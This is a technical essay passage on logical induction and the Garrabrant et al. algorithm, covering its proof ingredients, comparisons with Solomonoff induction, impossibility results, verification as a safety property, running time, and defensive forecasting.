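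The theorem concerns the long run, and LIA's first prices can be absurd. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm, written for simplicity rather than speed. In its sample run, the prices after one update are 1 for "the sky is blue" and 0 for "the sky is blue or the sky is green", even though the first sentence implies the second. Such prices would contradict the theorem only if they let some trader on the list gain forever at limited risk. LIA is also impractically slow, since it searches for prices by brute force and considers every combination of truth values for each candidate.

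### What the proof uses

To prove a similar theorem for some other ideal of reasoning, one would probably have to find substitutes for a few ingredients.

The most basic is a list of traders that a program can generate. The traders don't have to run in polynomial time, but the list can't include every trader that eventually finishes its work each day. If a program could generate that list, the construction would produce a computable market that none of these traders could exploit. But as the previous section explained, a trader with enough time can compute any such market's prices in advance and exploit them. Svozil proves a similar result for ordinary price paths. If the program that generates the prices is known and the price changes at every step, some computable trader profits at every step.

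The opponents' losses also need a limit, so that the losses of some can't cancel out the gains of others, and their weights have to shrink fast enough that the firm's possible losses add up to a finite amount. The errors in the search for prices must also add up to a finite amount. If MarketMaker allowed the firm to gain one cent every day, the firm could gain $1 in 100 days and $1,000 in 100,000 days, so its gains could grow without limit and there would be no contradiction.

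Finally, the market must be able to compute how its opponents would respond to any prices it might set, and there must be prices at which their combined order gains nothing. Because their orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The proof uses no knowledge of mathematics beyond the stream of theorems. LIA contains no facts about prime numbers or the digits of π, and no initial estimate of which conjectures are likely to be true. MarketMaker doesn't use proofs, since it limits the firm's gains in every world, plausible or not. Only Budgeter uses the theorems, to determine which worlds are still plausible and how much money each trader has left. Any skill LIA has at predicting theorems comes from traders whose formulas happen to contain a useful pattern. LIA doesn't have to identify these traders in advance, because its list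 contains every efficiently computable trader, and the ones that bet badly lose their budgets.

*Counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof* tries to extend the same plan to a market in shares that involve counterfactual assumptions. It also combines the traders into a "supertrader" and looks for a fixed point, but it uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that assign a set of points to each point. Under such a rule, even a trader that jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents can have a settling price, provided that at exactly 50 cents it will accept any order between the two. The sketch still has to show that the fixed point is surrounded by a region where a program can verify that only tiny gains are possible.

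*Market Logic I* goes further and removes the built-in logic, so traders can buy and sell any kind of good, not just sentences. It does not define a computable market, and it too has to impose conditions on the goods to guarantee that fixed points exist.

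## What is gained and lost by defining the ideal through a property?

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents Solomonoff induction as a general theoretical ideal. Once someone has chosen a programming language for the hypotheses, Solomonoff induction allows exactly one correct prediction in every situation. Similarly, AIXI is one particular agent.

Logical induction has no single correct set of prices. LIA meets the criterion, but any other program that meets it is just as much a logical inductor.

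### What every logical inductor inherits

A theorem that follows from the criterion alone holds for every logical inductor, however it computes its prices. To prove such a theorem, one can suppose that a market has some defect and construct an efficiently computable trader that would profit from it forever.

A simple example is the trader that profits from any gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ". When the gap is g dollars, the trader earns g² dollars in every plausible world. If the gap were 20 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would earn 4 cents on each of those days and exploit the market. So in every logical inductor the squares of the daily gaps add up to a finite amount, and the gap shrinks to zero. This argument doesn't involve MarketMaker or TradingFirm, so it would also apply to a faster logical inductor that somebody discovers later.

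Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 requirements that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning about logical facts. They designed LIA to meet only two of them: a program can carry out the method, and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They then derived ten more from the criterion. For example, the prices become coherent in the limit, they don't get stuck at 0 or 1 for sentences the axioms leave open, and the reasoner learns to trust its future opinions more than its current ones. They count these results as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. They also say there is ample room to disagree about how well LIA meets some requirements, because some hold only in the limit or with errors that vanish slowly.

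Before 2016, members of the same group had worked on some of these requirements separately. An earlier paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues gives a method for sequences of sentences whose truth values look random to any quick computation. The method learns how often such sentences are true. Showing that it also had the other good properties would have taken further work.

The properties of a single ideal object don't always carry over to programs that approximate it. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of programming language and is uncomputable. Its defenders reply that the priors for different languages come to agree as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate the prior. But computable approximations to Solomonoff's method do not always come to agree with each other, so anyone who wants a guarantee for an actual program has to prove it for that program.

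### Lists of requirements that no program can meet

The risk in defining an ideal through a property is that nothing may have the property, or that no program may. Both problems came up in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012), which starts from a list of desired properties. The probabilities assigned to sentences should be consistent with what the reasoner knows, agree with ordinary logic when they are all 0 or 1, and let evidence confirm universal claims such as "all ravens are black".

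Some priors make it impossible to confirm a universal claim. Suppose a reasoner's prior treats each raven's color as a separate toss of a fair coin. After any number of black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is still one half, and the probability that the next 20 are all black is about one in a million. The probability that every raven in an endless supply is black is zero, so the reasoner is certain from the start that some raven isn't black, and no number of black ravens can change that.

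Hutter and colleagues rule out such priors with two conditions. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that every number has a given property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Under the Cournot condition, a claim that could be true must not have probability zero.

The strongest form of the Cournot condition, which covers every sentence that is true in some possible structure, contradicts the Gaifman condition. The Gaifman condition gives probability zero to some of these sentences, which are true only in structures whose objects the language can't adequately name. Hutter and colleagues therefore exempt such sentences from the Cournot condition and prove that some probabilities meet both conditions. With a prior of this kind, the reasoner's belief that all ravens are black approaches 1 as the reasoner sees more black ravens.

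That makes the list consistent, but a program may still be unable to meet it. Hutter and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way "fictitious" because many of its operations are incomputable. They say the main challenge for the future is to find reasonable approximations.

The next year, Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California proved a theorem that rules out approximations that converge to such a prior. The result came out of a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced its publication. It concerns two kinds of sentences:

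- A Π1 sentence says that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form.
- A Π2 sentence says that for every number x there is a number y such that x and y together pass such a test. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

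Suppose a program assigns probabilities that converge over time, respect some basic logic, and approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. Sawin and Demski proved that the limiting probabilities of some short, true Π2 sentences must then be arbitrarily low.

To see where the conflict comes from, let G be the sentence "for every k, the probability of G is below 1/k on some day after day k". G is a Π2 sentence because a program computes the probabilities.

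Suppose G is false. Then for some k, the probability of G is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This claim is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1. But it implies that G is false, so the probability of G must approach 0, which contradicts the lower bound of 1/k. So G is true, and its probability keeps falling below every fraction 1/k. Since that probability converges, its limit is 0, and the program ends up assigning a true sentence a probability that approaches 0.

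Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the prior of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation. They also conclude that no method can meet four plausible requirements at once: it is computable, it is coherent in a weak sense, it never becomes certain of anything without proof, and it becomes certain of a universal claim as it sees all the cases.

A logical inductor doesn't meet the last of these. If a universal claim is true but the axioms don't prove it, the price settles somewhere below $1, even though every case holds when checked. Without the theorem, this would look like a flaw in the algorithm. LIA also fails two requirements that the theorem doesn't rule out: it isn't efficient, and it doesn't select which questions are worth computing time.

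Requiring that a program be able to meet a standard can also bear on older disputes in philosophy. De Finetti held that a rational person's probabilities need to add up correctly only over finitely many alternatives, while standard probability theory also requires this for infinite lists. On a broad class of outcome spaces, no program can compute probabilities that obey the finite rule but break the infinite one.

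### Is computability the real difference?

It is tempting to say that the advantage of logical induction is that it is computable and Solomonoff induction isn't. But Solomonoff's hypotheses may run for any length of time, while the traders in logical induction have to run in polynomial time. With the same limits on both sides, the difference disappears:

| Competitors | Predictor that does almost as well as every competitor | Market that no competitor exploits |
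|---|---|---|
| All programs that always finish | No program can be one | No program can be one |
| Only programs within a time limit | A slower program can be one | A slower program can be one |

The upper left entry has a short proof. For any prediction program, one can write another program that prints, at each step, whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor does badly on this sequence forever, while a competing predictor that contains the second program predicts every bit correctly.

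Removing the time limit on traders wouldn't make a market's prices correct immediately, because a trader with access to every theorem could still earn a finite amount before the prices became correct.

A mixture of time-limited predictors has a good guarantee of its own. If a predictor q has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives any data at least w times the probability that q gives them. A common scoring rule gives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits when an event that had probability p happens. Under this rule, the mixture's total penalty never exceeds q's by more than log₂(1/w) bits. For a predictor with a weight of 2^−20, that is 20 bits, however long the sequence. The bound holds on every day, which is more than the logical induction criterion alone guarantees. The closest counterpart is the limit on what each trader can gain from LIA, but that limit comes from LIA's construction and needn't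 hold for other logical inductors.

Hutter also defined a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must output an estimate of its total future reward along with its action. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length for those showing that a given program never overestimates. To choose each action, it then runs every program with such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. This takes about t × 2^l steps per action, which for l = 100 is about 10^30 times the limit for a single program. Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program with such a proof.

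So AIXItl meets a satisfiable criterion, but a rather odd one. The criterion compares programs by the reward they can be proved to get, so a program that does very well doesn't count if there is no short enough proof that it does. That reward is also an average under AIXI's own mixture of environments, which no program can compute exactly.

More importantly, logical induction and a time-limited mixture differ in what their guarantees cover. The mixture's bound applies only to predictions that later data confirm or refute. A mixture fed a stream of theorems would learn to predict the stream, but the bound wouldn't cover sentences that never appear in it. The logical induction criterion does constrain the prices of those sentences, because it values shares by their worth in plausible worlds. For example, if the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, the prices of φ and ψ must add up to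 at least $1 in the limit.

Other predictors could also satisfy the mixture's bound, so a theorist could define ideal prediction either by that property or by a particular mixture.

### Does the criterion ask too much?

A property may be the wrong one to require even if a program can have it. For example, the logical induction criterion excludes a market that uses a logical inductor's limiting prices from the start because, as explained earlier, a trader can exploit any market whose prices never change.

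A market that knows every digit of π can also fail the criterion. Suppose the deductive process announces one digit each day, and the market computes the digits in advance, pricing every sentence about a single digit at $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false. On day n, a trader considers the sentence "tomorrow's digit is a 7" and orders n × (1 − p) shares at price p. If the price is $1, it orders nothing. If the price is $0, it gets n shares for free. Those shares will be worthless tomorrow, but today there is still a plausible world in which the sentence is true and the trader is n dollars ahead. The trader cannot lose money and its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

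The trouble arises because a gain counts even if it exists in only one plausible world and on only one day. The definition could instead require that a trader's gains be unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability, but constant prices would still be exploitable. Suppose a market treats an endless sequence of 0s and 1s as tosses of a fair coin. The trader described earlier, which tries the ten-digit strings one at a time, eventually reaches the right one whatever the true sequence is, and on that day it is $1,023 ahead in that world. With longer strings, its gains grow without limit in every world.

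Another possible change would require the trader's worth in some world to keep growing toward infinity, so that isolated peaks don't count. Constant prices seem to fail this test as well. At every digit, one of the two continuations costs at most half as much as the string so far. A trader that always follows the cheaper continuation can therefore find, for every n, a string of n digits that costs at most 2^−n dollars. If it spends 2^−n dollars on each of these strings, it gets at least one share of each for at most $1 in total. In the world where the sequence follows this path, every share pays out and the trader's worth grows toward infinity. Because orders must be continuous, the trader can't switch abruptly between two continuations with nearly equal prices. But when prices are constant, it can sell a bad choice for what it paid and try again, so a full proof looks routine.

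The two changes do work together, at least for constant prices that are coherent and give every theorem probability 1. At such prices, every trade is worth zero on average by the reasoner's own probabilities. If a trader can lose at most $1, the worlds in which it is $1,023 ahead on any given day have a total probability of at most 1/1,024. The trader can be far ahead in different worlds on different days, but the worlds in which its worth grows toward infinity have a total probability of zero.

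Researchers have also studied a relaxed criterion, called *weak logical induction*, which a market with constant prices can meet. This may matter less than it seems, because a constant market can do well only if somebody has built the right answers into it for one particular deductive process. LIA is *universal*, meaning that it takes the lists of any deductive process as input and meets the criterion for that process. A method that ignores its input can't be universal, since one process may list φ and another "not φ", and no fixed price for φ suits both.

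According to an unpublished proof, mostly the work of Sam Eisenstat, a universal method meets the weak criterion only if it also meets the original one. This account of the proof is from memory, and the theorem may need further technical assumptions. If the theorem is correct, relaxing the criterion would add only markets tailored to particular deductive processes, which rely on foreknowledge instead of induction. It would also be a reason to define the ideal as a method that works for every deductive process, which is stricter than the 2016 definition.

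The forum post *Universal Inductors* describes how to use a single market for every deductive process. Each day, the market's prices form a complete probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and they meet the logical induction criterion for a deductive process that never lists anything. To apply the market to arithmetic, one matches each basic sentence with a position in the sequence and, on day n, conditions the distribution on everything the deductive process for arithmetic has listed so far. The same market can be used for set theory by conditioning on different lists. The post gives no proofs, but describes many of its claims as analogous to theorems in the 2016 paper.

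### Is every logical inductor a market of traders?

LIA finds its prices by simulating a market of traders. Another logical inductor might work quite differently, but there is always some market of traders that clears at its prices.

To see why, take a trader T that doesn't exploit the prices, and let Budgeter limit its losses. Then add a trader M that always places the opposite order. If T buys a fifth of a share at 60 cents, M sells a fifth of a share at that price. The orders cancel, so the market clears at the inductor's prices.

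So far this would work for any prices. The prices matter because M also has a budget and loses whatever T gains. If T exploited the prices, its gains would be unlimited and M would eventually go broke, leaving nobody to take the other side of T's trades. If T doesn't exploit them, its gains stay below some limit, such as $5, and M can keep trading forever with a budget of $6.

To cover all efficiently computable traders at once, M takes the other side of their combined order. Giving these traders a finite total budget isn't quite enough. If the kth trader had weight 2^−k and could gain 4^k dollars, its weighted gain would be 2^k dollars, and no budget for M could cover all the traders. Each trader's gains are limited, so some weights are small enough to keep the total weighted gain finite, but there may be no program that computes them.

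The prices of every logical inductor are also the prices of a market that contains all the efficiently computable traders and one extra trader, M. The proof is so simple that it should work for other definitions of exploitation too. But it doesn't show how a logical inductor works inside, because M may hold all the knowledge. If M only cancels the other traders' orders at whatever price is on offer, the market clears at many different prices, including the inductor's. For the market to clear only at the inductor's prices, M would also have to buy below them and sell above them, so it would already need to know them.

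### Choosing among logical inductors

The main drawback of defining an ideal through a property is that many programs have the property and the definition gives no way to rank them. One logical inductor might learn a useful pattern within weeks and another only after billions of years. If you changed a logical inductor's prices for the first million days, it would still be a logical inductor.

LIA has many versions because its traders can be listed in any order. Moving a trader from position 10 to position 1,000 divides its weight by 2^990, so the trader may need to gain vastly more before the prices reflect the pattern it exploits. The existence theorem holds for both versions. A version with a well-chosen order might perform well, but the order would be the reason, and the criterion doesn't specify how to choose one.

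The theorems also give little help with a program that only comes close to meeting the criterion. IAFF User 240, a participant in an online discussion of the 2016 paper, points out that its theorems rely on the program resisting all the infinitely many efficiently computable traders. If it resists only finitely many, the theorems no longer apply. The program would still have some good properties, but someone would have to work out from scratch what they are.

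Solomonoff induction also leaves the choice of programming language open, but this choice has a limited effect. A translator lets a program written for one language run in another. If c bits are enough for a translator in either direction, each language's prior gives every string at least 2^−c times the probability that the other gives it. Switching languages therefore raises the total penalty by at most c bits.

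*Universal Inductors* asks, but does not settle, whether the limiting probabilities of any two universal inductors are related in the same way. If they aren't, two reasoners could both meet the criterion and still end up disagreeing by ever larger factors about longer and longer strings.

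## What can be promised or checked on a given day?

In every logical inductor, the price of each theorem approaches $1. To rely on the prices, someone would also need to know how long to wait, for example until a given theorem's price stays above 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can work out the waiting time for every theorem.

### Why no program can calculate the waiting time

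Suppose there were such a program, f, which takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and returns a day. If φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every day after that one. If φ isn't a theorem, f can return any day.

With f, one could find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- The proof search goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
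- The price search goes through all whole numbers b and all days after f(φ, 1/b), looking for a day on which φ costs 1 − 1/b dollars or less.

If φ is a theorem, the proof search succeeds, and the price search finds nothing because f is right about theorems. If φ is not a theorem, it has no proof, but the price search succeeds. A logical inductor's prices approach $1 only for theorems, so the price of φ approaches a limit below $1. If that limit is 97 cents, for example, the price search succeeds by b = 50 at the latest, because the price is below 98 cents on every late enough day.

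One of the searches therefore always ends, and we can tell whether φ is a theorem by which one does. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so f can't exist.

Waiting much longer than necessary doesn't avoid the problem, because any computable formula that always gave a late enough day would serve as f. So for any computable formula, even a tower of exponentials in the length of the sentence, there is a theorem whose price is still too low, by more than some margin, after the day the formula gives. For a single theorem and margin, the waiting time is just a number that some program prints, but the difficulty is in finding the right number for each theorem.

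The argument applies to any program whose prices approach $1 for theorems and for nothing else, so it would be unfair to count this against logical induction in particular. A market that priced every sentence at $1 from the start would have no waiting time, but it would also price falsehoods at $1.

### A limit on each trader's gains

LIA does guarantee a limit on each trader's gains that holds every day. By the inequality in the existence proof, the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars is worth less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars in every plausible world. If it reached that limit, the whole firm would gain at least $1, which MarketMaker prevents. For the trader at position 10 with a budget of $1, the limit is 3 × 2^11 = $6,144.

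For example, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader to show that a logical inductor learns to recognize theorems. A fast program generates one theorem a day, and the trader buys a share of that day's theorem if it is cheap. Its holdings in theorems not yet proved never total more than one share. Suppose it buys a whole share at 90 cents or less and, to keep its order continuous, tapers the order to nothing at 91 cents. It can never be down more than 91 cents, so a budget of $1 doesn't restrict it.

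There is always a plausible world in which all the theorems are true, and in that world the trader gains at least 10 cents on each whole share it buys. Since the trader's worth stays below $6,144, it buys a whole share fewer than 61,440 times, however long LIA runs.

If the deductive process listed each theorem the day after the trader bought it, and the trader could tell at once, the trader could buy every day. From day 10, when the trader joins the firm, the new theorem could then cost 90 cents or less on at most 61,439 days. Those days add up to about 168 years, and they don't have to come early. LIA could price the theorems well for a million years and then underprice some more of them.

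### Why this limits errors but sets no date

The limit is much less useful when proofs are slow. Suppose the deductive process lists the nth theorem on day 2^n. The trader buys the 10th theorem on day 10 and waits until day 1,024 for the proof. It then buys the 1,024th theorem, whose proof appears on day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. LIA can underprice all the theorems between those two without this trader gaining anything from it.

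Each wait is exponentially longer than the one before. The trader will still buy fewer than 61,440 whole shares, but that limit offers little practical reassurance, because even the wait for the third share is very long.

In practice the trader may wait even longer. On day n it uses at most n steps to recompute each of the deductive process's lists, so it may detect a proof long after the proof appears.

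A larger budget would let the trader hold more unproved shares at once, but the conclusion would be the same. With $11, it could hold 12 shares instead of one, and the limit on its gains would rise to about $6.3 million.

Arbitrage avoids the delay of waiting for a proof. Suppose the trader at position 10 profits from any gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ". It earns the square of the gap immediately, so the squares of the daily gaps add up to less than 6,144. A gap of 20 cents or more therefore occurs on fewer than 153,600 days, no matter how slow the deductive process is, but we can't tell from this bound when the last such day will be.

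It can be possible to calculate a limit on errors even when no program can calculate the waiting time. Similarly, the program from the first section that guesses whether another program will halt changes its guess at most once, but there is no general way to calculate when.

The limit also doubles with each position in the list of traders. About a million programs are shorter than 20 bits. If the list is ordered by length, a 20-bit program comes after all of them, and the limit on its gains has more than 300,000 digits.

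The limit is this large mostly because position k has weight 2^−k. The weights 1/(k(k+1)) also add up to 1, and the proof works with them too. The limit then becomes 3 × 2^b × k(k+1) dollars, which is about $6 trillion for position one million and a budget of $1. That is still a lot to lose before learning a pattern, but it is no longer absurd on the scale of a long computation.

### Properties that a finite record can violate

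Suppose someone has written a program and believes it is a logical inductor. Knowing what kind of property the logical induction criterion is helps in working out how to check this.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which mean that some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, which mean that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction precise. It describes a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such runs.

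A run that violates a safety property does so at some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation. For example, a system that must handle requests in the order they arrive breaks that rule permanently once it serves a later request before an earlier one.

A liveness property is one that a run can still satisfy after any finite beginning. Termination is an example, because a program might still stop on the next step however long it has been running, so no finite record can show that it will never stop.

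Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (a safety property) and eventually stops (a liveness property).

The logical induction criterion is purely a liveness property, meaning that any finite record of daily prices can be continued in a way that meets it. If LIA sets the prices from then on, the result is a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether the criterion is met. If every sentence is instead priced at 50 cents from then on, the result is not a logical inductor. So a finite record of prices cannot show whether a program meets the criterion.

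A correct logical inductor could produce absurd prices for a while, so the absurd prices in the sample run of the Monastic Academy's Python program don't prove that it has a bug. A program with sensible prices on its first thousand days could still fail the criterion.

The limit on traders' gains, on the other hand, is a safety property. If the trader at position 10 with a budget of $1 is ever worth $6,144 in a plausible world, the program isn't a correct implementation of LIA with that list of traders. One could detect this by running the trader on the recorded prices and adding up its trades.

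Adding a deadline often turns a liveness property into a safety property. Watching a program run can refute "this program will stop within 1,000 steps", but not "this program will stop". The limit on gains plays a similar role for logical induction. A market meets the logical induction criterion if, for every k and b, it keeps the gains of the k-th trader's copy with budget b below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, because a trader that exploited the market would have a copy with unlimited gains.

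One could therefore define the ideal by these limits instead. The new criterion would be stricter, but a computer could still meet it, and breaking the limits on a single day would be enough to show that a program doesn't. However, it would exclude many logical inductors only because they learn in a different order from LIA, which follows an arbitrarily ordered list.

### Checking the code

A proof about the code can establish that a program meets the criterion, but testing can't. The natural approach is to prove that the prices meet MarketMaker's condition every day, which is that the firm's trade on day n gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world. The existence proof uses no other property of the prices.

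The condition is a safety property, since a failure on day n can be seen on day n. Checking it doesn't require trying every combination of true and false, which MarketMaker's search does. The condition covers all worlds, including inconsistent ones, so the firm's best case is the world in which every sentence it buys is true and every sentence it sells is false.

Suppose that on day 5 the firm buys 0.05 shares of φ at 70 cents and sells 0.04 shares of ψ at 30 cents. It can gain at most 1.5 cents on φ and 1.2 cents on ψ, or 2.7 cents in total. The limit for day 5 is about 3.1 cents, so these prices pass. They would fail if the firm made the same trade on day 6, when the limit is about 1.6 cents.

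Checking any number of days this way can't establish what happens on later days, so covering all days requires an argument about the program itself. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that after day n the firm is worth at most 1 − 2^−n dollars in any world. If it holds after day n, it also holds after day n + 1, because that day's trade adds at most 2^−(n+1) dollars.

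This part of the proof is easy for a program that releases prices only after they pass the check. It doesn't need Brouwer's theorem, which is used only to show that acceptable prices exist and that the search for them will end. A programmer could therefore replace the brute-force search with a faster method that sometimes fails, and keep the same guarantee, as long as the program checks every proposal and falls back on the slow search when necessary.

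The daily check doesn't catch mistakes in TradingFirm or Budgeter, so these parts of the code deserve more suspicion than the search for prices. If a bug left the list of traders empty, for example, the firm would never order anything and any prices would pass. A full proof also has to show that the list contains every efficiently computable trader, that each copy stays within its budget, and that Budgeter doesn't change a trade the trader can afford.

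### Has anyone done it?

The Monastic Academy's program shows that the algorithm can be written as ordinary software, but it is not a verified implementation. Its author wrote it to accompany an article explaining logical induction to software engineers.

No machine-checked proof that LIA is a logical inductor seems to have appeared by December 2026. Machine-checked proofs do exist in a neighboring subject, open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's source code before they choose their moves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a version of the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. The results add no axioms of their own. A reader who trusts Lean still has to check that ten definitions, such as those of a program's code and the length of a proof, mean what they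 are supposed to mean.

The work was intended partly to make it easier to search for new proofs with automated tools such as large language models. It builds on a Lean library for arithmetic and for encoding statements about proofs as statements about numbers.

A formal proof for LIA would similarly leave a few definitions for people to inspect, mainly those of a market, a deductive process, an efficiently computable trader and exploitation. The existence theorem might need less logic than open-source game theory does, because it holds for any deductive process and doesn't depend on the structure of proofs. It would need a formal treatment of polynomial-time programs and Brouwer's theorem, which already has machine-checked proofs. The theorem about waiting times would need more logic, since it relies on no program being able to decide which statements are provable in arithmetic.

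### How long does LIA take?

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA. They say the running time is underspecified, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries fractions, and that they chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They also describe the running time of logical inductors as "abysmal".

Budgeter has to check every combination of true and false for the sentences that a trader has bought or sold. For 100 sentences, there can be up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The formula for the trader's reduced order contains a term for each combination that is still plausible, so MarketMaker has to process all those terms.

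The program then has to search for prices. With 20 sentences and prices in steps of 10 cents from $0 to $1, there are 11^20 possible lists of prices, or about 7 × 10^20. Steps of 10 cents are far too coarse if some trader switches from buying to selling when a price changes by a tiny fraction of a cent.

Bisection is much faster for a single sentence. If the firm buys at a low price and sells at a high one, one can test the price halfway between them, keep the half in which the firm must switch from buying to selling, and repeat. A hundred steps narrow the price to within 2^−100 dollars. Bisection doesn't work when there are many sentences whose orders depend on each other's prices. Finding an approximate fixed point is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in the 1990s, and most researchers believe these problems have no polynomial-time solution.

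Exact fixed points, which may be irrational, are even harder to find. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis studied fixed points of formulas built from much the same operations as traders' orders. They showed in 2010 that even getting reasonably close to an exact fixed point can be as hard as comparing sums of square roots, for which nobody had a polynomial-time method. MarketMaker avoids this problem because it accepts any prices at which the firm gains very little, whether or not an exact fixed point is nearby.

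Exact prices would bring little benefit in any case. The most the firm could gain would fall from under $1 to zero, so the limit on a trader's gains would fall from 3 × 2^(k+b) to 2 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For position 10 and a budget of $1, the limit would fall from $6,144 to $4,096.

Accepting larger errors would make more sense. LIA's tolerance on day 100 is 2^−100 dollars, but the proof works as long as the tolerances add up to a finite amount. A tolerance of 1/(n(n+1)) dollars on day n also keeps the total below $1, and on day 100 it is about a hundredth of a cent.

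Changes like this can't make LIA fast in the usual sense, since no logical inductor for arithmetic computes its prices in polynomial time. Repeating each day's prices for a very long stretch of days, to give the computation time to catch up, doesn't help either, because traders could use that time to work out the prices in advance and exploit them. For comparison, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a decision-making agent that needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests.

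Running time and speed of learning are also hard to separate, because a "day" is not a fixed amount of computing. The construction in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, which skips most days, produces a market that reaches good prices in far fewer days. But this saves no computing time, because its fourth day takes as long as day 65,536 of the original. A useful measure would have to compare the accuracy of prices with the total computing time used. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some tradeoff between the two and leave its form as an open problem.

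## Can a practical program meet a weaker version?

Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare LIA with Solomonoff induction rather than with the fast approximate methods that statisticians use every day. They hope LIA will help indirectly; Solomonoff's method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now commonplace in machine learning. The researchers also expect engineers to find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an algorithm that provably behaves well.

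A more direct approach is to weaken the criterion. LIA has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, but a program that only has to pass a short list of tests may be able to do so quickly, with a stated error after a stated number of steps.

### Forecasts that a bettor cannot beat

Eleven years before LIA, *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studied a game about yes-or-no events such as rain. Each day a skeptic announces how many tickets that pay $1 if it rains they would buy at each possible forecast p. The number of tickets, S(p), is a continuous function of p, and a negative value means a sale. The forecaster then chooses p, which is also the price of a ticket in dollars. The skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

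The forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) is positive for every p, the forecaster chooses p = 1, and the skeptic pays the full dollar for each ticket.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, the forecaster chooses p = 0, and the skeptic sells tickets for nothing.
- Otherwise S(p) is zero somewhere, because it is continuous, and the forecaster chooses a p at which it is zero.

The skeptic's money therefore never grows, whatever the weather. With one event, bisection finds a good forecast in a few steps. MarketMaker solves the same problem for many sentences at once. The idea of defensive forecasting is older than the 2005 paper, and *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits its essentials to Leonid Levin.

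The method turns laws of probability into forecasting programs. One writes down a betting strategy that would get rich if the forecasts violated the law, then chooses forecasts so that the strategy can't gain. Vovk and colleagues derived a program called K29 this way. For each candidate forecast p, it adds up the errors of all past forecasts, with the most weight on those close to p, and searches for a p at which the sum is zero.

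In a simulation of 1,000 fair coin tosses, with ten halvings per forecast, K29 performed almost identically to a standard rule that forecasts roughly the frequency so far. The simulation then continued with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. They rose when the ones began, but slowed around one half.

### How fast the errors shrink

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an explicit error rate. In its setting, a test is a function Φᵢ(x, p) that weights each day based on the information x available that day and the forecast p. One test might give every day weight 1, another might give weight 1 to Mondays and 0 to other days, and a third might give weight only to days with a forecast near 30%. A test's error is the average of Φᵢ × (y − p) over all days so far, where y is the day's outcome.

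The forecaster keeps a running total Rᵢ of Φᵢ × (y − p) for each test and combines the totals into one function,

S(p) = Σᵢ Rᵢ × Φᵢ(x, p).

It then chooses p as in the game against the skeptic, so that S(p) × (y − p) is zero or less for either outcome. When the outcome arrives, the sum of the squares of the running totals changes by

2 × S(p) × (y − p) + (y − p)² × Σᵢ Φᵢ(x, p)².

The first term is never positive, and the second is at most M², where M² is the largest possible value of Σᵢ Φᵢ². After T days the sum of squares is therefore at most M²T, so no running total is larger than M√T and no test has an error above M/√T.

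For example, 100 tests with weights between −1 and 1 have an M of at most 10, so after a million forecasts the error on every test is at most 1%. With one test for each day of the week, only one test has any weight on a given day, so M is 1 and 10,000 forecasts are enough for the same bound. But the 1% is an average over all 10,000 days, which allows a total error of 100. If that total falls on the 1,429 Mondays, the Monday forecasts can still be off by 7 percentage points on average.

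Each forecast takes little computation. If evaluating d tests takes about d steps, a forecast takes about d steps times a logarithmic factor for the halving. An approximate zero is good enough, as long as the approximation improves over time.

The weaker version needs M²/ε² forecasts to reach a given accuracy. This number can be calculated because the tests form a fixed list and the answer to each question arrives right after the forecast. By contrast, no program can calculate how long a logical inductor needs to recognize each theorem.

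### Which tests are worth passing?

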